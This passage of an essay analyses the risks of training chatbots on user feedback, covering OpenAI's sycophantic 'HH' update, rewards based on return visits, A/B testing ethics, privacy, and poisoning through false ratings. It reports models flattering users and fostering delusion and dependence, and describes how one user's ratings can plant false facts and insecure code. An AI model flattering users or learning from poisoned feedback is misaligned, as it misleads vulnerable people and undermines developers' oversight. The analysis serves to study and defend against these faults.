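Next-day returns cover a longer period than thumbs ratings, but they favour the same reply, because the users who come back are the ones who still have a problem. Something similar may have happened with HH, which did better on both users' preferences and daily returns. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but if it measured satisfaction by return visits, that change would also have favoured HH. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. That is often true, but users may also return because they have become dependent on it.

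Improving users' mood during a session can fail to improve their well-being over time. In a month-long trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user with chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots raised positive feeling in the moment by 2.5 percentage points more, but this benefit shrank with repeated sessions. After a month, the difference between the groups was 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Training that rewarded users' mood after each session would therefore favour the relationship-seeking chatbots, despite their having no detectable benefit for either measure of health over the month.

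Other effects appear only when researchers follow people over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. One study randomly assigned people to repeated conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. A company that rewarded a model for return visits could also be rewarding it for making human interaction less satisfying, since people who enjoy human company less may turn to the chatbot more.

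*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise models for users' well-being, attributes sycophancy to ratings that don't distinguish emotional support from agreement. Under its proposal, someone must decide what is good for the user. Sharma and colleagues warn that an assistant that replaces a user's values with its own can disempower that user, even if the intention is good. When a user wants help with a router or a plane ticket, the company can avoid this problem by checking whether they got what they asked for. When a user wants advice about a friendship, the company could ask a month later whether they were glad they followed it, but people who still believed something false would probably say yes.

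### Trying out replies on users

Even a model with a perfect reward has to try unfamiliar replies to learn how users respond to them, and some of those replies will be worse. In the original broadband case, asking 1,000 customers the question would help 255 more of them than answering at once. In the version where 90 in 100 customers mean the router, the same trial would leave 45 more without help, and the company doesn't know beforehand which case it is in.

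If nobody knows which reply is better, it seems fair to assign customers to one at random, as doctors do in trials of treatments. Refusing to experiment leaves every customer with the current model's faults. This argument is much weaker if the developer already suspects that one reply is harmful, or if a failure does more harm than wasting a few minutes. Williams and colleagues cite ethical problems, along with expense, as reasons not to train their models on real people.

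Consent also differs between a product and a study. Liang and colleagues' participants agreed to take part, were paid, and were protected by an ethics review. Users in an A/B test may not know they are in one. The volunteer phase that OpenAI proposed would solve this for the people who sign up, but volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, and the users most at risk from a sycophantic model might not be among them.

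Companies can limit the harm mainly by testing a version before anyone uses it, giving it to only a few users at first, and withdrawing it quickly if something goes wrong.

Testing a model before any users talk to it protects them best, but it mostly catches faults that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI ran safety checks before its A/B test of HH. The checks that could block a release dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

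Releasing a new version to a small share of traffic limits how many people a fault can affect, but it also makes rare faults harder to find. Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations a day and the new version harms one user in every 1,000 conversations. In three days, a release to everyone would harm about 300 people, while a release to 1% of traffic would harm about three. The company would have to find those few cases among 3,000 conversations, and there would be a 5% chance that none of the 3,000 showed the fault. Average ratings wouldn't reveal it in either release, since one bad conversation in 1,000 barely changes an average, so somebody has to search for the fault by reading or classifying the conversations.

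Rollback limits how long a fault lasts. Cursor can replace a bad version within hours, while OpenAI took about four days after fully releasing HH to finish withdrawing it. Rollback works only if the company has a good earlier version, and it can't undo a decision that a user has already made on the model's advice.

Developers can reasonably reply that some faults never appear until many people use a model. OpenAI's tests and its A/B test failed to stop HH, and public complaints exposed the fault within two days of the full release. OpenAI also learned that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before. It has since made changes, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 gives over two thirds fewer sycophantic replies than earlier models. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found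 that the later GPT-5.6 Sol did less to encourage delusions or dependence.

This is a good argument for studying how people use a model, but studying use doesn't require training on users' approval. OpenAI could have searched its logs for distressed users without using thumbs ratings as a reward. Real use reveals a fault sooner only if the company is looking for it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI wasn't yet doing that search. Altman and other executives had received strange emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them.

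### Private conversations as training data

Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one Claude.ai conversation in 300. People described abuse, illness, money problems and suicidal thoughts. A company that trains on such conversations has to keep them for some time, and a language model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training text.

Training on whole conversations makes it harder to avoid using private information. To judge whether the sixth reply was good, the developer may need to know what the user revealed in the second message. Removing names and addresses protects people to some extent, but a detailed account of a divorce can identify someone without them, and removing those details would also remove the information needed to judge the reply.

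Rewards that measure long-term benefit need even more personal data. A thumbs reward needs only one conversation, but a company that wants to know whether someone was better off a month later has to link several conversations to the same person, and perhaps ask about their life. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analysing single conversations, and they acknowledge that they often couldn't tell whether users had acted on the model's advice as a result. Protecting privacy can therefore conflict with avoiding short-sighted rewards. A company could reduce the conflict by asking a small group of volunteers for long-term data and collecting less from everyone else.

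Giving feedback can also change how long a company keeps a conversation. Anthropic kept rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, which is why Sharma and colleagues used them to study trends over a year. Users who press thumbs-down on a reply about their health may not expect this, so a clear notice next to the button would be useful.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data in training. One possible ground is consent, which must be informed, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. Another is the company's legitimate interests, provided that users' rights and interests don't outweigh them, and users can object to processing on this ground. The company needs a further justification, such as explicit consent, to use information about health, sex life, religion or political opinions,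 all of which people routinely discuss with chatbots.

Some risks remain even when a user consents to training. Someone who asks for advice about a partner also discloses information about the partner, who isn't there to agree or object. And if a user withdraws consent after training, the company can delete the conversation from its logs, but removing its influence from the model's weights is much harder. Waiting a few weeks before training on a conversation would at least give the user time to change their mind.

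The choice between opt-in and opt-out also affects what the model learns. A service that uses conversations only from people who have agreed gets less data, and probably less about embarrassing or painful subjects. Using conversations unless people object provides more data, including some from people who never noticed the setting. Either way, if the service respects refusals, its data will under-represent private matters, so the company can learn little about how the model handles those matters from the remaining users' good ratings.

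### False ratings

Some users give false feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, 2025) found that a single user, using only prompts and ratings, could make lasting changes to how a model behaves for everyone. In the experiments, this feedback taught models false facts and fake financial news, and led them to write less secure code. The models' general abilities didn't suffer, so ordinary capability tests probably wouldn't reveal the change.

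Deliberately false feedback adds to the problem of honest but misleading feedback. Peng and colleagues' reward model changed markedly when they corrected 0.3% of its labels, and an attacker would choose false labels for their effect on the model. Ratings from thousands of other people may not dilute the attack, because few of them may have rated replies on the same subject.

A company can limit how much any one account contributes to an update. This probably wouldn't reduce quality much, since Jin and colleagues got better results from many users than from the same amount of data from a few heavy users. A determined attacker can open more accounts, though, so the company may also want several unrelated users to support a correction before the model learns it. That rule would discard some of the most valuable feedback, such as a correction from the first customer to notice that the broadband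 company's instructions are out of date. The company could keep such corrections by checking surprising claims against a reliable source, but that takes more work.

The company should also keep a record of the ratings behind each update, so that it can retrain without them if they turn out to be false. Rewards based on checked outcomes, such as a router coming back online, are harder to fake than ratings.
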